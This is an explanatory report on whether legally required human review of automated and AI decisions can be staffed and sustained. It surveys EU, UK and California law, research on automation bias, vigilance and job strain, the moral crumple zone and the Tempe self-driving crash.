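# Can legally required human review of automated and AI decisions be staffed and sustained?

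## What the law asks of human reviewers and what a sustainable role would be

In human review of automated decisions, a person checks what a software system decides or recommends and has the power to change the result. Laws in the European Union, the United Kingdom and some US states now require it for many decisions about credit, work, public benefits, medical care and online speech. These laws create jobs or add duties to existing ones, and it is far from obvious that organisations can keep these roles filled without reviewers approving everything, burning out or leaving.

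In a hypothetical city benefits office, software scores every application for housing support and proposes to grant it, refuse it or send it for investigation. An official sees the score, a summary of the file and a button to confirm or change the proposal, and the decision goes out under her name. Most proposals are right, and the queue is long. She is a reviewer, a person whose job is to check an automated system's outputs and who can, at least formally, change or stop them. Her check is mandated review because a law requires it. Under the EU AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, the city is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority, and the company that developed the software is the provider.

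Her job can fail in several ways that are easily confused. Rubber-stamping means routinely approving outputs without forming one's own judgment. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output, or the absence of an alert, without adequate checking. The two often occur together, but an official who distrusts the score may still rubber-stamp it because she has only forty seconds per file. A vigilance decrement is a decline in how well people detect rare signals the longer they monitor. Burnout is a work-related state of exhaustion, mental distance from the job and a reduced sense of effectiveness. Turnover is the share of a workforce that leaves and needs replacing in a year. Burnout and turnover have to be measured separately, because people also leave jobs that do them no harm and sometimes stay for years with burnout.

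### Approval, monitoring and later review

The benefits official approves each case before it takes effect. Other reviewers watch a system that acts on its own and step in when something looks wrong. Still others see decisions only afterward, because someone complained or an auditor drew a sample.

The difference matters for staffing because approval work grows with the number of cases, while monitoring work grows with the hours the system runs, however little happens in them. Later review grows with the number of complaints or the size of the sample, which the organisation can partly choose. Reviewers who approve hundreds of mostly correct proposals tend to rubber-stamp them, and those who watch for a rare fault are prone to the vigilance decrement, a decline in attention over time. Staff who handle complaints may work carefully and still miss everyone who was wronged but never complained.

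*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers, defines human oversight as people deliberately monitoring a system and intervening to reduce risk. It divides the field a little differently, into three layers. Real-time oversight, which includes both approval and live monitoring, deals with single outputs, as when a radiologist corrects an error in one patient's AI-generated report. Systemic oversight deals with many cases together, as when a designer notices that a model's performance is drifting and retrains it. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual obligations.

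Unfairness between groups often shows up only in aggregate data. An official who sees one file at a time is unlikely to notice that the software refuses one group more often than another, however alert she is. If a law relies only on case-by-case approval, reviewers will therefore miss some errors, even with generous staffing.

### The EU AI Act

The Act's main provision on oversight is addressed to providers. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. High-risk systems include those for hiring, credit scoring, education and access to public benefits. Paragraph 4 lists five abilities that the system must give the people who oversee it, "as appropriate and proportionate":

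- to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, including for anomalies;
- to remain aware of automation bias;
- to interpret the output correctly;
- to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Paragraph 5 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. This is the only minimum number of reviewers in the Act's oversight rules, and EU or national law can lift it for police, migration, border and asylum uses if lawmakers consider two checks disproportionate. Recital 73, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, adds that the two may include the person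 operating the system, so in practice the rule may require only one extra person.

Deployers have their own duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The next paragraph leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the oversight measures that the provider has indicated. Neither paragraph sets a caseload, a minimum time per case or a ratio of reviewers to decisions. The benefits official's employer therefore decides whether she gets forty seconds or ten minutes per case, subject to whatever a regulator or court eventually reads into "necessary support".

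These duties do not bind anyone yet. An amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026), postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which cover hiring, credit and public benefits. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it postponed them to 2 August 2028. The law firm Cooley gives late technical standards as the main reason for the Annex III delay, since companies would otherwise have had to prove compliance without finished benchmarks.

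The Act will apply to systems already in service only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. Where a system is intended for public authorities, its provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but the amended text sets no such deadline for private deployers. If the city buys its scoring software before December 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design, the Act's oversight duties might not apply to the official's office until the summer of 2030. Demand for reviewers under the Act will therefore probably build up over several years.

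The same amendment softened the duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The amendment did not change the requirement in Article 26 that reviewers have the necessary training.

### Data protection law and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The article does not specify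 how competent the person who intervenes must be or how long they should spend.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so for years an organisation could argue that any human signature took a decision outside the article. The EU Court of Justice narrowed that argument in December 2023 in case C-634/21, which concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that supplies scores to lenders. The Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision when the lender draws strongly on it. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) interpret the test as whether the final decision rested decisively on the automated one, even if the person responsible had real power to decide otherwise. They conclude that a deployer could meet every oversight duty in the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under Article 22.

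On that reading, if the benefits official confirms nearly every proposal, her employer may be unable to rely on her presence. Yet a careful reviewer of an accurate system would also agree with most of its proposals, and the judgment gives no figure that separates the two cases. Laux and Ruschemeier add that outsiders can hardly ever prove whether a human made a given decision.

The wording of Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed GDPR amendments that would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that campaigns against the change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that an early compromise text among member states appeared to drop the rewriting of Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that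 the member states had settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reported that talks with the European Parliament begin only once its members have agreed their own position. Article 22 applies as it stands until the Council and the Parliament adopt a common text.

The United Kingdom has already rewritten its version in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which treats a decision as solely automated when there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. In judging whether involvement is meaningful, organisations must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the result. The Act also relaxes the general restriction on automated decisions, except where they rely on sensitive data such as health records, and keeps safeguards that include a right to human intervention.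 "Meaningful" is a stronger word than "solely" and is plainly meant to prevent rubber-stamping. The Act does not specify how much skill, authority or time meaningful involvement requires, though ministers can fill in some of this by regulation.

### Online platforms and California

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, covers review after a platform has made a decision. When a user complains about a removed post or a suspended account, Article 20(6) requires the platform to decide the complaint under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. The word "supervision" leaves open whether a person must read each complaint. The article's only requirement about time is that platforms handle complaints in a timely manner, which favours speed. The largest platforms must also publish how many people they assign to content moderation and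 what training and support those people get, but this requirement sets no minimum levels.

Two California rules are more specific about the reviewer. The Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since 2025, covers health insurers that use software to judge whether treatment is medically necessary. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed clinician competent in the clinical issue, may refuse care as medically unnecessary. The state privacy regulator's rules on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 2027, also define human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, must analyse it together with other relevant information, and must have authority to make or change the decision. The duty to look at other information is unusual and valuable, because a reviewer who sees only the output has no basis for disagreeing with it.

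| Rule | Competence | Authority | Time per case | Number of reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Necessary competence and training | Override, reverse or stop | Not set | Two for remote biometric matches; otherwise the deployer's choice |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Not set | Human intervention; after SCHUFA, real influence on the result | Not set | Not set |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20(6) | Appropriately qualified staff | Supervise complaint decisions | Not set | Not set |
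| UK Act of 2025 | Not set | Meaningful involvement | Not set | Not set |
| California, health insurers | Licensed and competent in the clinical issue | Sole power to refuse care as unnecessary | Not set | Not set |
| California, privacy rules | Able to interpret and use the output | Make or change the decision | Not set | Not set |

The last two columns are nearly empty. The EU's Platform Work Directive, a law on app-based work, is a rare exception because it requires sufficient staff for oversight. Leaving numbers out is defensible, since no single caseload suits both a radiologist and a complaints clerk. Article 14 of the AI Act ties oversight measures to risk, autonomy and context for that reason. The Commission must issue guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, which could be more specific. For now, an office that gives each reviewer thirty files a day and one that gives each reviewer six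 hundred can both show that their reviewers are trained and able to override the system.

Several of these rules also give organisations a reason to appoint a reviewer in name only. Under the GDPR, the UK Act and the California privacy rules, adding a person can exempt a decision from the stricter rules for automated decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier point to a similar provision in the AI Act, which exempts from high-risk status certain systems that are not meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment "without proper human review". The provider judges for itself whether the exemption applies, and no authority checks this before the system goes on sale. The cheapest reviewer who satisfies the wording is therefore valuable to the organisation, even if that person catches no errors.

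### Awareness of bias and the conditions that cause it

To Laux and Ruschemeier's knowledge, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. It requires the provider to enable reviewers "to remain aware" of automation bias. Their central objection is that this duty falls largely on the provider rather than the deployer. Psychological research links the bias to tiredness, training, accountability, interface design, workload, task complexity and the social setting. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the deployer controls most of the rest. Article 26, which sets out the deployer's duties, does not mention automation bias.

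They see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as a matter of notification, for example by adding a paragraph to the manual. The benefits official would learn from it that people tend to over-trust scores, but her queue would be no shorter. Some of the more promising measures, such as spreading the workload differently, may reduce the bias without making anyone more aware of it. Read literally, Article 14(4) does not cover those measures.

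The two scholars think the law can also be read less literally. Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, so they argue that a provider should have to show that its measures work. They also think it plausible to read Articles 14 and 26 together, so that the "competence, training and support" a deployer owes its reviewers includes help against automation bias. This seems a fair reading of the text, but it is still only their argument, and no court can test it until the duties apply.

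Enforcement would be hard even then. One bad decision seldom proves bias, because establishing a psychological tendency takes many data points, and re-running an office's work as an experiment would cost too much for most lawsuits. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the time stamps on decisions for signs of inattention. Deployers must keep the system logs they control for at least six months, so the time stamps should be available in some cases.

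The right answer may also be in dispute. Suppose that a provider of hiring software treats selection as fair when each group's rate is at least 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. The software invites four of ten men and three of ten women. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, so a reviewer using the provider's measure would find a problem. The employer may still judge the invitations fair, and discrimination law relies more on context than on fixed ratios. Without an agreed correct outcome, it is hard to say that a reviewer who followed the software made an error.

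By singling out automation bias, the Act may also encourage providers to design systems that push reviewers too far the other way, towards rejecting sound outputs. Laux and Ruschemeier note that the deployer and the people whose cases are wrongly decided bear the consequences of those mistakes. They suggest that technical standards under the Act should refer to the current state of research on automation bias. They think testing each oversight arrangement empirically might be the gold standard, but doubt that legislators or standards bodies will be willing to demand it for every high-risk system.

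### From an effective reviewer to a sustainable job

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the most careful account of what the official needs in order to do the job properly. It starts from the premise that oversight exists to reduce risk and argues that a reviewer is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

The reviewer needs causal power, meaning the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work is a "pseudo-option" and does not give her this power. She needs epistemic access, meaning sufficient knowledge of the situation, the risk and the action that would reduce it. She needs self-control, meaning the ability to choose a course of action and carry it through, which includes staying attentive. She also needs fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to reduce the risk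 and has no conflicting interest. All four come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the context.

Of these conditions, the laws cover causal power best and epistemic access partly. Self-control depends heavily on the job. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, which is so uneventful that a normal person's mind inevitably wanders and the oversight becomes ineffective, through no fault in the person's character or training. They also list exhaustion as a threat to epistemic access, self-control and intentions, and time pressure as a threat to epistemic access and causal power. Badly designed work can also damage intentions, for instance when people override sound outputs to feel needed. Accountability may sharpen attention, but a reviewer who must file a report after every override may let a doubtful output pass.

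On their account, moral responsibility consists of the first three conditions, so a reviewer who lacks real power, knowledge or self-control is not morally responsible for what the system does. Her employer or the public may still blame her, a pattern researchers call the moral crumple zone.

This conceptual analysis draws its list of helps and hindrances from existing psychology and doesn't measure how much each one matters. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study based on co-design workshops, connects the same four conditions to how work is designed. It suggests that people who find the role meaningful and can master it are more likely to bring the right intentions to it. That is plausible, though a workshop can't show whether the effect lasts.

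The four conditions describe a reviewer at a particular moment, but an official might meet all of them in her first month and none of them two years later. Because the legal duty has no end date, the role also has to be judged over time. Mandated review is sustainable if organisations can fill the posts and if reviewers stay in them, stay healthy and catch errors.

All four parts have to hold at once, because an organisation can easily achieve one at the expense of another. A post in which nobody expects any overrides may be pleasant and easy to fill but useless. A demanding team may find many errors in its first half-year and then lose most of its members. Filling a post also has to include making time for the work. If the city names an existing caseworker as reviewer without reducing her other work, it has met the formal duty but added no hours for review. Turnover affects quality as well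 as cost, because each new reviewer has to learn afresh how the system goes wrong.

The hardest part to observe is whether reviewers catch errors. The override rate, which is the share of outputs that reviewers change or reject, is not enough to show this. A low rate is equally consistent with an accurate system and an inattentive reviewer, and a high rate may result from reviewers wrongly overriding correct outputs. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible compliance tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive empirical evaluations. A checklist is enough to confirm that an official received training and that her override button works. Testing whether she would notice a wrongful refusal requires cases with known answers, and neither Article 14 nor Article 26 expressly requires a deployer to run such a test.

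## Theories of why checking a machine wears people out

A benefits official who catches wrongful refusals in her first month may miss them two years later, and researchers disagree about why. She may have lost the skill to recognise errors. Her attention may fade during the day, or boredom may make her mind wander. She may also be worn down by having a lot of responsibility but little control over decisions. An employer who picks the wrong explanation could pay for breaks or training and see no improvement.

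### Loss of practice

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses process plants and aircraft cockpits, where designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. That usually means monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails, and both tasks depend on skills the operator no longer practises. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with few actions, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. Bainbridge argued that after a long period of monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner. The operator also has to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

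The same holds for knowledge, because people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which their successors would never acquire. In the benefits office, someone who assessed applications for ten years before the software arrived has far more grounds for doubting a score than someone hired straight into reviewing.

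Checking is also an odd job, because the organisation installs a computer to decide better than a person and then asks a person to make sure that it decides well. The reviewer can't follow every step of the calculation, so can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge called the job "very boring but very responsible" for an operator who has lost the skill to take over. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual.

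If Bainbridge is right, reviewers should catch fewer errors the longer it is since they last decided cases unaided, however well rested they are. The problem should also be worst with the most accurate systems, because they give reviewers the least practice. Bainbridge concluded that such systems may need the greatest investment in training. She suggested a short period of hands-on control in each shift, or practice on a simulator. She advised against artificially raising the computer's failure rate to keep people alert, because operators would stop trusting it. Her warning is relevant to employers who plan to use seeded errors, which are known mistakes mixed in with real cases, although these don't make the system itself less reliable.

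Her paper is a short argument with little data of its own, and some of it doesn't apply to office work. The point about knowledge applies much better than the one about manual skill. A plant operator may have seconds to act and needs a practised hand, whereas a benefits official can read the file without that urgency.

### Exhausted attention or a wandering mind

Bainbridge took it as settled that nobody can effectively watch a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. She relied on the work of Norman Mackworth, who studied British radar operators during the Second World War to find out why they missed German submarines. Researchers still disagree about what causes this decline in performance, known as the vigilance decrement.

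One theory is that watching is hard work that drains a limited mental capacity faster than it can recover. Helton and Russell (2015) stress that this capacity consists of specific resources for executive processing, not general willpower. Another theory is that watching is so monotonous and easy that attention drifts from the task to private thoughts. *Relationships between mind wandering and attentional control abilities* (2015) gives this view some support, reporting that minds typically wander most during easy tasks and less as difficulty rises.

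On the depletion view, harder or faster work should make the decline steeper, and people need rest to recover. On the monotony view, more demanding work may hold attention better. *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* adds that rewards and motivation should help if boredom is the cause. In that case a break should also help, but mainly by interrupting the task, so half an hour of different work should help about as much as half an hour of rest.

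*The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness* (Grier, Warm and colleagues, 2003) tested the monotony view with a task that resembles approval work. Students played factory inspectors for 50 minutes and saw 20 parts a minute, one in 20 of them defective. Half pressed a key to reject each defective part. The others pressed it to accept each good part and held back for a defective one, like the benefits official who clicks "confirm" all day and stops only for a doubtful case. If routine clicking made people mindless, the second group should have found the work less effortful than the first and worried less about how well they were doing.

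The two groups gave their workload almost the same high rating, far above the rating from people who sorted playing cards, and worries about performance rose equally in both. Detection fell over time in both groups, though it fell less among those who clicked to accept. That group also wrongly rejected about 16 per cent of the good parts, compared with 3 per cent in the other group.

This counts against the idea that people who click through routine approvals are making little effort. It is weaker evidence that their capacity ran out. Only sixteen people in each group rated their workload, too few to rule out a modest difference, and a bored person who keeps forcing her attention back to a dull task may also end up exhausted. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* argues that early boredom theories could not explain why people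 find monitoring effortful and stressful, but that later mind-wandering theories can.

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence for both views. In some experiments higher demands made the decline worse, while in others people did better when the task was more varied or engaging. One study found a marked decline under low and high mental load but none at an intermediate level. That would reconcile the two views, but the result doesn't always replicate. Rest restores performance at least partly, and rewards have also helped, though only briefly.

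The review also covers theories in which people's capacity stays constant but they gradually stop applying it to the task. In one, a person unconsciously weighs the benefit of carrying on against whatever else she could be doing. An official whose overrides never seem to change anything would then have little reason to keep looking closely, and a rest break would not give her one. The psychologist Peter Hancock argues that performance declines over time because people are forced to keep watch at all. Hemmerich and colleagues think monitoring failures outside the laboratory, for instance among drivers of automated cars, are too well documented for him to be right, but they cite evidence that people perform better when they control the pace.

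### Demands and discretion in three review jobs

Robert Karasek's demand-control model comes from occupational health research and concerns jobs that people hold for years. Demands are the amount, pace and difficulty of the work, and control is the discretion a worker has over how to do it and the chance to use her skills. The model predicts the most strain where demands are high and discretion is low, so a heavy workload does less harm to someone who can decide how to handle it. The later job demands-resources model keeps the demands but widens control into a set of resources that also includes feedback and support from colleagues. In this model, excessive demands exhaust people, and missing resources lead them to withdraw from the work.

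Judging by what the work involves rather than by measured strain, the approval, complaint and monitoring jobs that mandated review creates would fall in different places on these axes. An official who must clear six hundred files a day has high demands and very little discretion. The law may let her override every proposal the machine makes, but it gives her no say over the pace, order or method of her work. A complaints reviewer also has demanding work, but she has far more resources to meet it if she can choose which case to open next, telephone the applicant and consult a colleague. She loses much of that advantage if her employer sets a daily quota.

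Someone who watches a fleet of autonomous vehicles is harder to place in the demand-control model. She has little discretion, because the vehicles determine when anything happens. The demands on her look low if one counts events, but high if Grier and colleagues are right that watching is hard work. The model therefore can't predict her strain until researchers establish how demanding it is to watch a screen on which nothing happens.

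Bainbridge summarises a preliminary 1979 study of process operators by Ekkers and colleagues that partly fits the model. Operators with highly controllable processes reported less stress and better health. Those with fast processes, or with frequent actions they could not make directly on the interface, reported more stress and worse health. But greater complexity was also associated with less stress, which fits the monotony view better than the idea that more demands simply mean more stress. These are correlations and may partly reflect which operators worked at which plants.

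The model implies that if two offices doing mandated review have the same caseload, there should be less burnout in the one where reviewers set their own pace and choose the order of their files. It also implies that stronger override powers will do little for reviewers' health if they still have forty seconds per file.

### The SMART model and a grading exercise

Parker and Knight's SMART model of work design sorts decades of research on good jobs into five characteristics. Stimulating work offers variety and problems to solve. Mastery means people understand their role and learn how well they are doing. Autonomous work leaves them some choice of timing and method. Relational work connects them with colleagues and the people they serve. Tolerable work doesn't overload them or place conflicting demands on them. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, by Cedric Faas and colleagues,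 applied this model to people who check AI outputs.

Its four co-design workshops, in which future users help design a tool, each had three participants with grading experience in computer science or psychology. An OpenAI model had marked two exercises with 41 answers each. The organisers said university rules required a human check and gave the participants 20 minutes for it. Anyone who tried to check all 82 answers had less than 15 seconds for each.

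Most participants began by marking every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI's. Afterwards, all four groups judged this unachievable and inefficient, because they had to make the comparison on top of reading and assessing every answer. Bainbridge described the same problem in 1983, citing an experiment in which computer assistance made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

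The participants reported frustration, stress, boredom, tiredness and feeling useless, sometimes several of these within one group. What they looked for affected how they felt. One person concentrated on answers with full marks, which seemed efficient, but felt bad about taking points away from students. Another in the same group looked for students who might fail because of an AI error and had a better experience.

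Some groups designed interfaces without an "accept" button for each test, because with one they slipped back into marking. They preferred to sort the answers and look at extreme or borderline ones. This makes the work more interesting and manageable, but only employers who are allowed to leave some outputs unchecked can do it. A benefits office whose officials have to approve every refusal can reorder the queue but can't skip most of it.

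These reactions are weak evidence about how the work feels. Before the exercise, the organisers told the twelve participants that such a task "can be very tiring, frustrating, and hard" and that people have not been able to improve the accuracy of AI systems. Hearing this may well have led them to report frustration. The workshops were also meant to produce design ideas, so they did not measure how many errors each approach would catch.

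The model is useful mainly because it treats boredom and overload as separate problems. A reviewer with fifteen seconds per answer can have too much to do and too little to think about. But the model is so broad that almost any unhappy reviewer lacks at least one of the five characteristics, which makes it hard to refute unless researchers say in advance which one matters. One fairly specific prediction is that reviewers who never learn what became of their corrections will lose motivation even at a comfortable caseload. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports this complaint among eight tutors over three months.

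### What more cases would do

Whether the benefits office should give its reviewers more files or fewer depends on why they miss errors. If their attention is exhausted, more files will make them miss more. If they are bored, more files may help, especially for someone who spends most of her shift waiting for something to happen. But an official who already confirms six hundred similar proposals won't be less bored by six hundred and fifty. If the monotony view is right, more varied files would help her more than additional ones. The predictions below follow from the theories and are not findings.

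| Change to the job | Exhausted attention | Monotony | Demand-control model | Loss of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More files per hour | Errors missed sooner | Helps if she was idle, not if the files are alike | More strain unless she controls the pace | No gain if she only confirms proposals |
| Harder and more varied files, same number | Faster decline | Better attention | More strain unless time and discretion also grow | Some gain in knowledge |
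| A quiet break | Restores attention | Helps about as much as a change of task | Small benefit, larger if she chooses when | No effect |
| Some files decided without seeing the software's proposal | More tiring | Better attention | Less strain if the caseload falls to make room | Restores skill |

The last change separates the theories best. An office could have half its reviewers decide a few files a day unaided, keep everyone's hours the same, and compare how many known errors each half catches in the rest of the queue. If the reviewers who decide files unaided catch fewer errors by the afternoon, exhausted attention is the likelier explanation. If they catch more from the first week, monotony is the likelier explanation. If they improve only after months, that would suggest they are recovering a skill.

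More than one theory may be true, because they describe effects that develop over different lengths of time. Attention can fail within an hour, strain builds up over months, and skill may take years to fade. A two-week holiday should restore an official's attention, but it won't make up for the practice she has lost.

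## The moral crumple zone and responsibility without control

When a tired or out-of-practice official lets a wrongful refusal through, she is the obvious person to blame because her name is on the letter, even if the main causes were the software, the caseload and a lack of training. Elish (2019), an anthropologist, named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can take the moral and legal blame for a failure, and that this protects the technology.

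Her argument has four premises:

1. Designers, managers, regulators and operators share control over an automated system, and the software handles much of what happens from moment to moment.
2. When the system fails, the operator is the person closest to the failure and the easiest to see.
3. Press coverage, official reports and public opinion therefore blame the operator more than her share of control justifies.
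4. This blame shields the technology, which keeps its reputation for working as designed, and with it the people who built and ran it.

Elish allows that this may happen by accident as well as by design. She also accepts that automation has made flying much safer.

Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps that had started automatically. Plant managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe where the trouble began and had kept the reactor running. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed human error in a front-page headline. The presidential commission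 described systemic problems but also stated that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident.

The second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The plane's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning resumed. French investigators listed the system's feedback and the crew's training among the causes, but American news outlets focused on the pilots' confusion. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors, though not yet on this plane.

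Elish points out that aviation certification counts an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. No certificate covers a failure in the handover itself, so the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially be at fault. Mandated review could produce the same result in an office. If the provider's documents state that a trained person will check every output, any faulty output she misses is by definition her failure.

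Elish acknowledges that the operators in both cases made serious mistakes. Her evidence for the third premise is a selection of headlines and quotations, which shows that such blame occurs but not how often. She also gives a counterexample from the 1980s, when a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and both press coverage and lawsuits targeted the machine and its manufacturer. Elish explains this partly by timing, because the harm emerged slowly and investigators had already blamed the manufacturer when the public heard of it. Patients' reports of pain were also the technicians' only way of knowing that anything was wrong.

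This limits how far the idea applies to office work. Errors in benefits decisions often emerge slowly and in large numbers, as the Therac-25 overdoses did, and by then an inquiry may have examined the software. An official is more likely to be blamed when a single wrongful refusal becomes a news story and her name is on the file.

### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, sat behind the wheel. Her job was to monitor the car and intervene only if the software failed.

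According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had deactivated the Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking, and its replacement system relied on the driver to brake in an emergency. Vasquez had been looking down for an extended period and looked up about one second before impact.

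The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. According to Streetsblog USA, Uber had cut the number of test drivers from two to one per car five months before the crash.

Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber "would likely not be at fault". Prosecutors declined to criminally charge the company, but in September 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reported that she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Police said she had been streaming a television show. Her lawyers said she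 had been looking at a work messaging program and that Uber should share the blame for leaving her alone in the car.

The case fits Elish's argument only in part. Uber escaped prosecution, but it settled with Herzberg's family, as *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* notes, and it lost its test programme in Arizona. Vasquez was not powerless either, since the NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But the NTSB also called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and Uber had done little to prevent it. She had some responsibility for the death, as did the people who removed the automatic braking and the second driver, but prosecutors charged only her.

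### Control, knowledge, liability and blame

Whether someone in Vasquez's position is a scapegoat depends on four things that people often confuse: causal control, knowledge at the moment of decision, legal liability, and blame. Sterz and colleagues call the first two causal power and epistemic access. A court can impose legal liability, while an employer or the public can blame someone whether or not a court is involved. Like Sterz and colleagues, *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) ties moral responsibility to control and knowledge, and it treats blame as unfair where either was missing.

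| | Safety driver in Tempe | Benefits official with 40 seconds per file |
|---|---|---|
| Causal control | Could brake and steer, but could not restore automatic braking or a second driver | Can override any proposal, but cannot give herself more time |
| Knowledge | Looked up about a second before impact; an attentive driver would probably have seen the danger in time | Sees the score and the summary, but can rarely read the file |
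| Legal liability | Pleaded guilty to endangerment; prosecutors did not charge Uber | The AI Act puts its duties on her employer and the provider; her own liability depends on national law |
| Blame | The police chief and the press turned to her within days | Her name is on the decision |

The official is a harder test of the concept than the safety driver because she has full authority over each decision. But reviewing six hundred files at forty seconds each takes six hours and forty minutes, her whole working day. Her authority may even make matters worse for her, since anyone who learns of the override button will assume she could have used it.

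A fair way to judge the reviewer is to ask whether a competent colleague with the same forty seconds would have caught the error. Suppose the software refused an application because it had read a monthly income as a weekly one, and the absurd figure was on the summary screen. She should have noticed it, and it is reasonable to criticize her. If the error could only be found on page nine of a tenancy agreement, a colleague would have caught it only by luck, and blaming her would fit Elish's description of a moral crumple zone.

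This comparison treats the forty seconds as fixed, but her employer chose them. The employer therefore remains answerable for every error that needed more time to catch, however careless the official was about the obvious ones. There is some case for expecting her to refuse to sign what she can't check, particularly if she is a licensed professional, but she would have to risk her job to correct an arrangement in which she has the least power.

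### Whom people blame in experiments

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) tested how outsiders divide blame. Participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian while one driver drove and another supervised. Either driver could be a human or a machine. In some cases, the first driver made an error and the supervisor failed to correct it. In others, the first driver was on a safe course and the supervisor wrongly took over. Participants rated how far each driver was to blame and had caused the death. The ratings for the machine combined those for the car and the company that made it.

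When both drivers had made an error, participants blamed the machine less than the human. The gap was about 17 points among the 786 people analyzed in the first study and about 13 among the 382 in the second. Participants seemed to blame the machine less because a human was present. In the second study, blame for the machine after a crash averaged 75.6 points when it drove alone but 59.5 when a human supervised it. Participants thought the humans and machines equally competent, so a lower opinion of the machine does not explain the result.

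Other results from the same experiments are evidence against a general tendency to blame the human. When only one driver made an error, that driver received most of the blame, with no significant difference between human and machine drivers. The gap between human and machine also disappeared in a third study, which used dilemmas where the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) contradicts the main finding, reporting that participants blamed the machine driver more, regardless of the type of accident or which driver was supervising.

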